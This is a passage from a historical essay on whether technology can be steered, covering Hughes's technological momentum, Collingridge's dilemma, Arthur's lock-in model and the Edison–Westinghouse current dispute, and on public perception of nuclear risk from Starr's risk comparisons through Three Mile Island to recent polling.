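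Ellul allowed that people might change course if enough of them understood what was happening, so he was not quite a fatalist. Few engineers liked the book. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, the Scottish radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt blamed its gloom on Ellul's upbringing on "a diet of printed paper", and said his own diet had included wood shavings and brass filings.

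In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner took seriously the idea that technology can get out of control, without accepting that machines have a will or a logic of their own. He asked when people lose control. One answer was drift, in which the unintended side effects of many people's separate decisions add up to a result that nobody chose. Another was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. In Winner's account, a large technical organisation does this by gaining control of its market and influence over its regulators, looking for a mission that fits its equipment, promoting the need that it serves, and finding a crisis that justifies further growth.

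This account is more useful than Ellul's because a historian can check it against any surviving records of who lobbied the regulator or wrote the memorandum proposing a new mission. Winner also offered a remedy, "epistemological Luddism", in which a group of people would disconnect a technology for a while to find out what had come to depend on it. This is closer to removing the jack wires from a stocking frame than to smashing it. It would work better for an office's telephones than for a city's water supply.

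### Hughes and large technical systems

The historian Thomas Hughes studied electricity to try to explain in detail why some technologies are harder to redirect than others, which neither Ellul nor Winner did. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) treats generators, wires, power companies, banks, engineering schools and regulators as parts of one electrical system. A change in any part puts pressure on the others.

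Hughes's history of the gyrocompass is an example. In the nineteenth century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed the magnetic compass. Longer-range guns then made errors in direction more serious. The compass had become what Hughes called a "reverse salient", a part of a system that lags behind the rest, named after a section of a military front that has fallen behind. Inventors, including the American Elmer Sperry, concentrated on the problem with money from a naval arms race, and by the eve of the First World War they had a compass that didn't depend on magnetism.

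*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) summarises the overlapping phases into which Hughes divided the life of a large system. During invention and development, an inventor designs something and finds engineers and backers for it. During technology transfer, others carry it to new places. Managers then extend the system during the growth phase and try to use more of its capacity. A power station that could supply 10,000 kilowatts but averages 2,000 has a "load factor" of 20 per cent, and most of its costs are the same whether or not it is busy. Its managers therefore look for customers who need power when others don't, such as factories that run in the daytime, when fewer people need electric light. As the system grows, it gathers momentum and takes on a local style. Chicago, for example, had a few large stations, while London had dozens of small ones.

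Inventors and engineers are prominent early in a system's growth, and managers and financiers later, because growth brings problems that inventors are not especially good at solving. This shift is one reason makers' control tends to weaken even when nothing has gone wrong.

Technological momentum has several sources. The most obvious is capital, since owners want to keep using a plant they have paid for, and lenders want their money back. The sums that AI companies have committed to data centres are a recent example. Equipment can also outlast its purpose. During the First World War, the US government began a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power the manufacture of explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished. In 1933, after years of argument over its use, the government made it part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a regional electricity and flood-control programme.

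Trained people can also make a technology hard to steer. In a 1969 essay, Hughes described German chemical engineers who had learned to make ammonia from hydrogen under very high pressure. When that work was largely done, they and their firm looked for other uses for the same skills, moving on to wood alcohol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with imported oil. In December 1933 the firm, by then part of IG Farben, signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price for it. The engineers' skills gave the firm a strong reason to want such a customer, though they did not force it to sign.

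Organisations, suppliers and laws also add to momentum. Hughes notes that Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to give up a product in which it had invested skill and money, so he repeatedly had to start companies as well as invent machines. A supplier with a factory full of specialised tools is similarly reluctant to change. Laws can fix a system's boundaries or technical standards, and changing a law takes time even when most people favour the change.

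The writer Doug Hill objects on The Society Pages that "momentum" suggests movement, whereas the result is often paralysis. He cites Microsoft engineers who had to build each new product on top of Windows. The objection is fair, but movement and paralysis can occur in the same system. An electricity company, for example, may expand quickly and still be unable to change its voltage.

### Edison and direct current

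Thomas Edison opened his first central power station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. This low voltage was fairly safe but wasted power over distance. Sending power P at voltage V takes a current of P/V, and a wire with resistance R then loses (P/V)²R as heat, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth. Edison had no cheap way to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer, so his customers had to be within about a mile of the station.

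Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, removed this limit because a simple device called a transformer can change its voltage. George Westinghouse began selling alternating-current systems in 1886. By then Edison had most of the elements of momentum: stations, copper mains, factories, trained electricians and agreements with city governments, all designed for direct current.

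Edison tried to make the public afraid of his rival, Westinghouse. In February 1888 his company published a pamphlet headed "A Warning", which described deaths from high-voltage wires. That summer Harold Brown, an electrical consultant, killed dogs with alternating current at Edison's laboratory and then in front of an audience at Columbia College. The first dog at Columbia survived shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current before 330 volts of alternating current killed it. Sceptics pointed out that the dog was already in poor condition by then. When New York decided to execute murderers by electricity, Edison recommended Westinghouse's machines, and Brown helped the state get some. In 1889 a newspaper printed letters from Brown's office showing that he had been working with Edison's company.

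Edison stood to gain from the fear, but it had some basis. Alternating current is more likely than direct current of the same voltage to stop the heart, and New York's overhead wires were badly insulated. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in view of a crowd, and the city began cutting dangerous wires down. But making the wires safer did not require switching to Edison's direct current. Edison pressed unsuccessfully for legal limits on voltage that would have crippled his competitors.

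Edison lost control of his company before he lost the argument against alternating current. In 1889 his backers combined his businesses into Edison General Electric, in which he held only a minority of the shares. In 1892 they merged it with Thomson-Houston, a competitor that sold alternating-current equipment. Thomson-Houston's managers took most of the senior posts, and the new firm dropped Edison's name to become General Electric. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair with alternating current in 1893 and won the contract for the generators at Niagara Falls.

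The investment in direct current did not vanish, however. Engineers developed rotary converters, which turn alternating current into direct current, so power companies could build efficient new stations and still supply the old districts. Some buildings in Manhattan went on receiving direct current until November 2007. Edison's system had enough momentum to last 125 years, but he did not stay in charge of it and it did not become the standard.

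Hughes denied that the outcome was inevitable. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* explains his view that engineers might have made direct current work if they had put enough effort into its problems. They eventually did make it work, and some of the world's longest power lines now carry high-voltage direct current. But the necessary converters became practical only in the 1950s, too late for a city that wanted cheap light in 1893.

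### The Collingridge dilemma and reversible choices

David Collingridge of Aston University set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody yet knows what harm a young technology will do, and once it is established, it is hard to control because it has become part of many other arrangements.

Collingridge thought that a rule requiring proof of safety before anyone may use a new technology would call for knowledge that people lack at that stage. He preferred to work on the problem of power, by keeping choices reversible. He argued that decision-makers should assume they will turn out to be wrong, and should favour technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. In practice this means small units, short building times, modest investment and several suppliers.

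Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 extra megawatts in ten years. It could start building one large station now and finish it in ten years, or it could start a 100-megawatt station each year, each taking two years to build. Suppose demand then stops growing after four years. If the company chose small stations, it will have started four that it may not need, but it can decide not to start the fifth. If it chose the large station, it will have an unfinished station and a contract to complete it.

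The small stations will probably produce more expensive electricity if the forecast is right. Reversibility is a kind of insurance against a wrong forecast, and Hughes's managers, who were concerned with the load factor, had good commercial reasons not to buy it. Trial and error also requires that mistakes be survivable, so it is a poor remedy if the first error kills many people.

Countries that adopt a technology late face a milder form of the dilemma than the first adopters, which have no earlier example to study. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues in *Momentum* that developing countries can study how cars or airlines affected richer ones before making the same commitments. A country with few motorways can look at an American suburb and see some of the consequences in advance.

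### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur showed that a technology can become hard to dislodge even without managers, lobbyists or force of habit. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use, as long as everyone else uses it too. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, all drivers will choose it. This is called lock-in, and the side that wins need not be better.

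His main model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of user. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience. Let n(A) and n(B) be the numbers of people who have already adopted each. In a version with simple numbers, the users get these payoffs:

- A type-1 user gets 10 + n(A) from A and 7 + n(B) from B.
- A type-2 user gets 7 + n(A) from A and 10 + n(B) from B.

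Users arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be of either type. They choose whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keep it. At first, type-1 users choose A and type-2 users choose B, so A's lead rises and falls at random. A type-2 user will choose A when 7 + n(A) is greater than 10 + n(B), which means when A leads by more than three, and is indifferent when the lead is exactly three. Once A leads by four, everyone chooses A, and each new user increases the lead.

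| A's lead over B | What a type-1 user gains by choosing A over B | What a type-2 user gains by choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 40 | 43 | 37 |

The same thing happens in reverse if B gets four ahead. If indifferent users toss a coin, one technology locks in after an average of 12 users. Even an observer who knew every payoff exactly could not predict which one.

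The last row of the table shows why small subsidies fail. When A leads by 40, a type-1 user gets 50 + n(B) from A and 7 + n(B) from B, and will choose B only for a subsidy above 43. Even a type-2 user, who initially preferred B, needs more than 37, so a subsidy of 30 would change neither type's choice.

Suppose a government wants B to win and pays each newcomer just enough to choose it. If it starts when the technologies are level, it needs four B users in a row. Half of them would choose B anyway, so the expected cost is about 3 units. If it waits until A leads by 40, it needs 44 in a row, at an expected cost of about 825. Intervention is cheapest when the government has the least evidence about which technology is better, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Arthur (1989) stresses in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of the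 theory, that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo a lock-in.

In this example neither technology is better overall, and only the type-2 users lose when A wins. Arthur also described a case in which everyone loses, which Puffert sets out in *Path Dependence*. In this case all users are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 to the first user but gains 3 for every ten. Each user sensibly chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters.

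The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that somebody would notice such an opportunity. If B had an owner, the owner could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert answers that the owner would have to know how good B will become, and people often don't know that about a new technology. This seems right, but if nobody could have known better at the time, lock-in was not a market failure that a well-meaning official could have corrected.

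The evidence for the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, is weaker than its fame suggests. The economic historian Paul David argued that typists and employers were stuck with an inferior layout because typing schools had happened to teach it first. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, which few typists would retrain for.

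Railway gauge is a better case of an early choice that lasted. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways in England, set the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that width from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Most engineers came to prefer a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use his, because a new line is worth much more if its trains can run on the neighbouring one.

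### Bicycles, missiles and English town councils

In the 1980s the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that technologies have no natural direction of development. Their main example was the bicycle. Young sportsmen liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because it was dangerous, while women, tourists and older men saw the danger as a defect. Makers produced different machines for these groups, and nobody could tell at the time which would survive. According to Hughes's account of this view, the relative power of the groups decided what the bicycle became.

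This explains the early variety of bicycles better than it explains what followed. The low bicycle with air-filled tyres was faster as well as safer, so even racers wanted it. Bicycles have kept roughly the same shape since the 1890s, although the groups who ride them have changed greatly.

Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, studied nuclear missiles, which look much more like a case of Ellul's automatic progress because they became steadily more accurate over several decades. MacKenzie interviewed the engineers and found that greater accuracy was only one of several directions the technology could have taken. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pursued the greatest possible accuracy because that was the problem it knew how to solve, while other laboratories and manufacturers cared more about reliability and cost. The laboratories' work also influenced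 strategy, since generals could plan for attacks on silos once missiles were accurate enough to hit them.

MacKenzie later compared missiles with airliners, which used similar navigation equipment. Once the equipment was accurate enough to guide a plane across an ocean, airlines stopped paying for more accuracy and asked for more reliability. This is strong evidence against a single path of progress, because much the same technology developed differently for different customers. It is weaker evidence that anyone could easily have changed course, since a laboratory that had spent twenty years learning to build accurate instruments, and whose sponsors now had plans that required them, had plenty of momentum.

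Hughes himself thought that people could tame technology. His favourite example was electricity in England, where he found that local councils had held back large power systems for years. Laws passed from 1882 onward protected the councils' authority over supply within their boundaries. According to Hughes, greater London came to have 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 different types of supply. A Londoner's home and office could run on different kinds of electricity. British engineers, who were as good as those in Chicago or Berlin, rightly complained that boundaries "of medieval ecclesiastical origin" were limiting their systems.

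The councils got what they wanted, but it made electricity expensive for Londoners. In resisting one system's momentum, they also helped create a patchwork that gained its own momentum and became difficult to change. In 1926 Parliament set up a body to build a national grid, and engineers then spent years converting equipment to a common frequency.

In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview with American Heritage, Hughes rejected the idea of technology as something "out there" that acts on people. But he also spoke of a burden of technological history, because people have to live with equipment that others designed for different purposes. Americans, for example, drove large cars designed for cheap petrol long after petrol had stopped being cheap. In a 1994 essay, he reconciled these views by arguing that society has more influence over a system when it is young, but the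 system gains more influence over society as it matures.

*Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* (Zachary, 2014) describes how Hughes grew more hopeful with age and came to believe that a public with more technical knowledge could monitor and control even complex systems. Zachary, who admired him, doubts that more public knowledge would be enough.

### A cancelled airliner and systems in decline

The American supersonic airliner is one of the clearest cases of a government stopping an expensive technology. President Kennedy announced the programme in 1963 to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build together the year before. A plane flying faster than sound produces a loud boom along its whole path. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and by the end 27 per cent of surveyed residents said they could not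 learn to live with them.

Boeing won the contract for the airframe at the end of 1966. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom the following year, and other opponents attacked the cost. President Nixon supported the plane, as did the trade unions whose members would build it. But in March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, and the programme ended after the government had spent around a billion dollars.

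Ellul's theory fits this case badly, since the faster plane lost, but Hughes's fits it quite well. Airlines had reserved more than a hundred of the planes, but no prototype had flown, no pilots had trained on the plane and no passengers depended on it. The programme had cost a lot of money but had not yet become part of a larger system.

In Britain, a Labour government came to power in October 1964 wanting to cancel Concorde. But the 1962 treaty with France had no withdrawal clause, and the government's lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages, so the project continued. Only the two countries' national airlines ever bought the plane, and they flew 14 of them between 1976 and 2003. The treaty gave Concorde momentum that the American programme lacked, and a withdrawal clause might have prevented this.

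Mature systems can also shrink, as Sovacool and colleagues show. They add three phases to Hughes's: reconfiguration, when a system's managers adapt it to new pressures; contestation, when others challenge their control; and decline. Electric streetcars appeared in American cities in 1888 and provided all public transport there by 1914. In August 1929 people in Burlington, Vermont, celebrated by burning their last streetcar. By 1937 only 4 per cent of the cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, and half relied on buses alone.

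Streetcars had everything Hughes thought gave a system momentum, including tracks, power supplies, trained staff and legal privileges. The companies even used the law to drive out "jitneys", the informal taxis that had taken up to half of some firms' passengers. Streetcars still gave way to buses, which were faster and more comfortable, and to cars, which many more people were buying. This is limited comfort to anyone who wants to control technology, because the system that replaced streetcars was at least as hard to steer.

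British coal is a more encouraging example, because deliberate policy played a larger part. The London smog of 1952 killed thousands, and Parliament responded with clean air laws and smokeless zones. Later governments encouraged homes to switch to gas, and Margaret Thatcher's government set out to break the miners' power. After privatisation, power companies also switched to gas. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, more than seventy years after the smog. Sovacool and colleagues caution that few fully established systems disappear altogether.

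### Momentum or repeated decisions

*Keeping Steady As She Goes* describes a theory of how industries develop in which politics matters mostly while rival designs are competing, and momentum takes over once one of them has won. Sovacool and colleagues suggest instead that continuity results from constant effort by people who benefit from the present system. For example, Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, delayed signing contracts with independent wind and solar producers. Its managers were working to keep the country's power supply from changing quickly, though an outsider might not have noticed their effort.

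Which account is right affects how much an election can change. Defeating a system's supporters may be enough if the system persists because they keep winning arguments, but it won't achieve much if the system persists because replacing it would be ruinously expensive.

Records of decisions can help show whether a technology persists because of repeated decisions or momentum. If officials considered an alternative every few years and the same companies paid to defeat it, repeated decisions are a good explanation. If nobody proposed an alternative, habit or cost may be the reason, although people also keep quiet when they expect to lose. A change of government is more revealing because it replaces the decision-makers but leaves earlier commitments in place. Britain's Labour government wanted to cancel Concorde but kept building it, which suggests momentum.

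Historians can also compare countries that had the same technology but different commitments. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites a study of how the United States, Britain and France developed their railways differently. Such comparisons are good evidence that more than one outcome was possible at the start, but weaker evidence of how hard it would have been to change course thirty years later.

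Arthur's model shows why the two explanations are difficult to separate. Every user in it chooses freely and sensibly, yet the market as a whole is stuck. It helps to ask whether the same people would choose differently without the earlier commitments, which a disaster occasionally removes. Before the earthquake of April 1906, cable cars ran along Market Street in San Francisco. The company that owned them wanted to switch to electric streetcars, but many residents objected to the overhead wires. The earthquake and fire wrecked the cable system, and within weeks the city's supervisors had approved the wires. The loss of the old equipment evidently made the change easier, but the company had also paid $200,000 to the city's political boss, who shared it with the supervisors.

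## Nuclear power and the first measurements of public fear, 1969–2000

By the late 1960s, American electricity companies were ordering nuclear reactors by the dozen, and the engineers who designed them wanted to know how much danger the public would accept in return for electricity. Pollsters had already asked people whether they worried about fallout from bomb tests, but not how that worry compared with their feelings about cars or cigarettes.

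### Starr's comparison of risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former head of a reactor company, tried to measure acceptable risk without asking anyone. He assumed that a society's behavior shows which risks it accepts. He compared the chance of death per hour with the benefit in dollars for activities such as hunting, flying and using electricity. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes his finding that people seemed willing to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they had chosen as from those they had not. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

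Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, and he had placed one of them, natural disasters, arbitrarily because they have no benefit. Without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks. Curves with such different slopes can't have a constant ratio of 1,000 between them. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating what the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the value of the industry's output, and thought neither figure was the correct one.

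Starr's assumption that behaviour shows consent is also doubtful. He noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, and inferred that society had judged the eventual level of risk acceptable. But Otway and Cohen point out that incomes roughly quadrupled while car travel grew about sevenfold, so the growth in travel may simply reflect that many more people could afford a car. Starr's broader idea, that people object more to a danger they have not chosen, has held up better than his calculations.

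### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave a questionnaire about 30 activities and technologies to Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and to their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the procedure in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* because they repeated it in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online.

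Some respondents ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill can prevent an accident, and whether people can think about the danger calmly.

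The researchers averaged the answers, which gave them nine numbers for each hazard. Many of these numbers rose and fell together, as some of the 2013 averages show:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Food colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills many people at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.56 |
| Causes dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| An accident or illness would be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 2.60 |
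| Harm comes later | 4.39 | 2.23 | 5.65 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 5.04 |

Nuclear power comes first and food colouring last on the top three scales, while food colouring comes first and motor vehicles last on the other two. Factor analysis finds such groups of scales across all 30 hazards and replaces each group with a weighted sum, called a factor. If each of the nine scales counts as one unit of variation, the first factor in the 2013 data accounted for 4.23 units, or 47 per cent, and the second for 3.31 units, or 37 per cent. Two numbers per hazard therefore preserved 84 per cent of the variation in the original nine.

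Researchers have to name the groups that the mathematics produces. They called one factor dread, meaning that a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and fatal. They called the other unfamiliarity, which covers dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood. The division was less clear in 1978, when catastrophe and dread were partly grouped with unfamiliarity, than in later studies.

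### Why nuclear power came first

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, summarised a decade of this work. The League's members and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and a group of experts ranked it 20th. The League ranked X-rays 22nd and the experts ranked them 7th, so laypeople did not fear everything that gave off radiation.

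Laypeople had a possible disaster in mind, as *Rating the Risks*, an earlier paper from the same research group, explains. They did not think that reactors were killing large numbers of people each year. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in an especially bad year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the following year. That figure excludes later deaths from cancer, so the public's and the government's estimates are not fully comparable.

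The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year, whereas dread predicted the public's ratings much better than deaths did. Slovic also found that people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most. Unfamiliarity mattered less than is often assumed. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's results, when two hazards caused equal dread, people tended to rate the more familiar one as riskier. By 2013 nuclear power had dropped to tenth on unfamiliarity, but it was still second in perceived risk, behind handguns. A tsunami had wrecked three reactors at Fukushima in Japan only two years earlier. People evidently felt they understood nuclear power better than in 1978, but they still dreaded it.

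### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, stopped working. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but the building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. On average, people nearby received less radiation than they would have from a chest X-ray.

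Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area. Joseph Hendrie, the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told his colleagues that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Officials then warned that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. They were wrong, because the bubble contained too little oxygen, but newspapers around the world had already printed the warning.

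Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, used the accident to explain how an event that does little direct damage can have very large consequences. In their model, signals from an event pass through "stations" such as scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station drops some signals, strengthens others and adds its own interpretation. People respond to what reaches them, and their responses have further effects that spread outward.

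The signals from Three Mile Island were numerous, dramatic and contradictory. Kasperson and colleagues argue that heavy coverage can increase fear even when it is balanced, and that public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Fear also depends on what an accident seems to reveal. Passengers may learn nothing new about trains from a crash that kills dozens of people, but a small reactor accident suggests that the operators are not in control and that worse may follow. Hendrie's remark would have confirmed this for anyone who read it. Reassurance can also backfire, because regulators who call a risk small compared with others may sound as if they don't care about the people exposed to it.

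The accident almost ruined the company that owned the plant. Cleaning up the reactor took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. The commission stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and tightened its rules on training, equipment and evacuation plans. In a CBS News poll, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent shortly after the accident. Kasperson and colleagues think the accident may also have increased concern about chemical factories and genetic engineering. They note that operators worldwide began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks, which may have added to the danger because these are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

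Fear does not explain all of these costs. Half of a reactor core had melted because trained operators misunderstood their instruments, and a sensible regulator would have tightened the rules even if the public had remained calm. Kasperson and colleagues say that amplification can correct a technical analysis that counts only deaths, and that societies can also play down serious risks, as they did with smoking and with radon gas in homes.

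The model is better at describing a reaction than at predicting one. If the public had ignored the accident, a researcher could have said that the stations had weakened the signals. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they had a framework rather than a finished theory. Part of their funding came from a Nevada state nuclear waste office while the state was fighting a federal plan to bury the waste there. Nevada had a use for evidence that fear itself causes harm, though this does not make the researchers wrong.

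Amplification explains less of the public reaction to Chernobyl, where the direct harm was severe. On 26 April 1986, a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. Kasperson and colleagues cite "Thousands Dead!" headlines as an example of dramatisation, and the headlines were false when they appeared. But in 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. After the accident, American support for new plants fell to 34 per cent in the CBS poll.

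### Disputes over the measurements

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg called the apparent success of the Oregon approach, known as the psychometric model, "a statistical illusion". He thought it arose mainly because researchers had averaged the questionnaire answers. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (Sjöberg, 1996) found that the model explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in individuals' ratings.

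Suppose differences between hazards account for 20 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, and disagreements between people rating the same hazard account for the other 80 per cent. A model that perfectly predicted the average rating of every hazard would explain all the variation in the averages, but only 20 per cent of the variation in the individual ratings.

One reply to Sjöberg is that the model was meant to explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, not why some people fear nuclear power more than others do. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the effect of averaging people's ratings from the effect of comparing hazards. The model explained less when they stopped averaging, and also when they compared people instead of hazards.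 The two effects were about the same size. Sjöberg was therefore right that averaging makes the model look better, but his figure of 20 per cent was low partly because he compared people instead of hazards.

In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg proposed an alternative that uses a person's attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risk and specific fears to explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variation. This is a real improvement in prediction but a smaller one in explanation. If somebody rates reactors as dangerous because radiation frightens her, we still have to ask why it frightens her.

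In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the kind of society they want. Egalitarians, who distrust large differences in power, would be suspicious of a technology that depends on big companies and central control. Individualists, who dislike interference in markets, would worry more about regulation.

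Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, reports that such world views explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in perceived risk in earlier, mainly European studies. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory did somewhat better when he tested it on 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Egalitarian views had a correlation of 0.36 with concern about the dangers of technology, equivalent to about 13 per cent of the variation. But a scale of ordinary liberal and conservative opinions showed almost the same pattern of correlations across 36 public issues, so cultural world views may not explain much that political opinions don't. The theory may still help explain why some hazards become political causes, since a small average difference between people can matter a great deal when campaigners recruit from one end of the scale.

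The experts' ratings are not a neutral standard either. The ranking of nuclear power as 20th came from only 15 experts, chosen for their work on risk in general, including a lawyer and an economist. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg found that experts judge most risks much as the public does, but give much lower ratings to the risks they are responsible for managing. This might be because they know more about those risks, or because their jobs depend on them. When the US workplace safety agency proposed a new standard, Lynn (1986) noticed that scientists' choice of assumptions seemed to depend on whether they worked for industry, government or a university. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary of the study that had put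 the odds at two million to one.

### Did fear stop reactor building in the United States?

American companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the next four years combined and none in the decades after 1978. By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they had cancelled more than 40 earlier orders. The decline was almost complete by then, so the accident can't have started it. In 1977, when companies ordered just four reactors, more than two-thirds of Americans still wanted more reactors.

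Slower growth in electricity demand better explains the timing of the cancellations. Demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which nearly doubles it in a decade. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 2.5 per cent a year, which adds only 28 per cent over the same period. Reactors took about ten years to build, so companies had half-finished stations that they no longer seemed likely to need. They cancelled coal-fired stations as well as reactors, even though few people feared coal-fired stations.

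Reactors had also become very expensive. Those begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates, even without interest. In 1983 a group of public power companies in Washington state defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds after abandoning two reactors.

Fear contributed to some of these costs. Opponents went to court, and regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction. Both could delay a plant's opening while interest built up on its loans. A company that has borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent interest owes about $1.46 billion after a four-year delay. In June 1976 California's legislature banned new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The ban was a milder alternative to a ballot measure that voters rejected by two to one later that month. A determined minority could make reactors harder to build even while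 most people supported them.

The clearest case of fear stopping a reactor is Shoreham, on Long Island, New York. After Three Mile Island, a new plant needed an evacuation plan, and in 1983 the county government declared that no plan could get people off the island safely. The company finished the reactor for about $6 billion, but the state arranged to close it in 1989 before it ever operated commercially. Shoreham was unusual, though. The number of working reactors in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as companies completed plants they had already invested heavily in. This fits Hughes's idea of technological momentum.

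Voters elsewhere had more direct power. In November 1978, before either accident, Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to open their finished plant at Zwentendorf. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. France connected around 40 new reactors to its grid in the 1980s. A single state company ran the programme, used standard designs and could borrow with the government's support. In the United States, slow growth in electricity demand and high costs had stopped new orders before most people turned against nuclear power, and fear then made it harder to resume them.

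### The return of support

American opinion recovered slowly and unevenly. Gallup found 62 per cent in favour of nuclear energy in 2010. Support dipped after Fukushima the following year but did not reach its lowest point, 44 per cent, until 2016, when fuel was cheap and no new accident had occurred. By 2025 it was back at 61 per cent. The Pew Research Center, which asks about building more plants, found that support rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 59 per cent in 2025. It increased among both Republicans and Democrats.

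Some of this is probably because fear has faded as fewer people remember Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. But people can also support a technology that still frightens them if they want what it provides. Between 2020 and 2025, energy prices jumped, many people came to see reactors as a way to limit climate change, and technology companies began looking for more electricity. A poll about support can't separate the effects of these changes from a decline in dread.

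Public approval has not made reactors cheap to build. Two new reactors in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion. In 2017 companies in South Carolina abandoned two others after spending about $9 billion. Reopening an old plant is easier than building a new one. The older reactor at Three Mile Island, which the accident had not damaged, ran until 2019, when it closed because it was losing money. In September 2024 its owner announced plans to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres.

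## Gene splicing, modified crops and nanotechnology, 1973–2025

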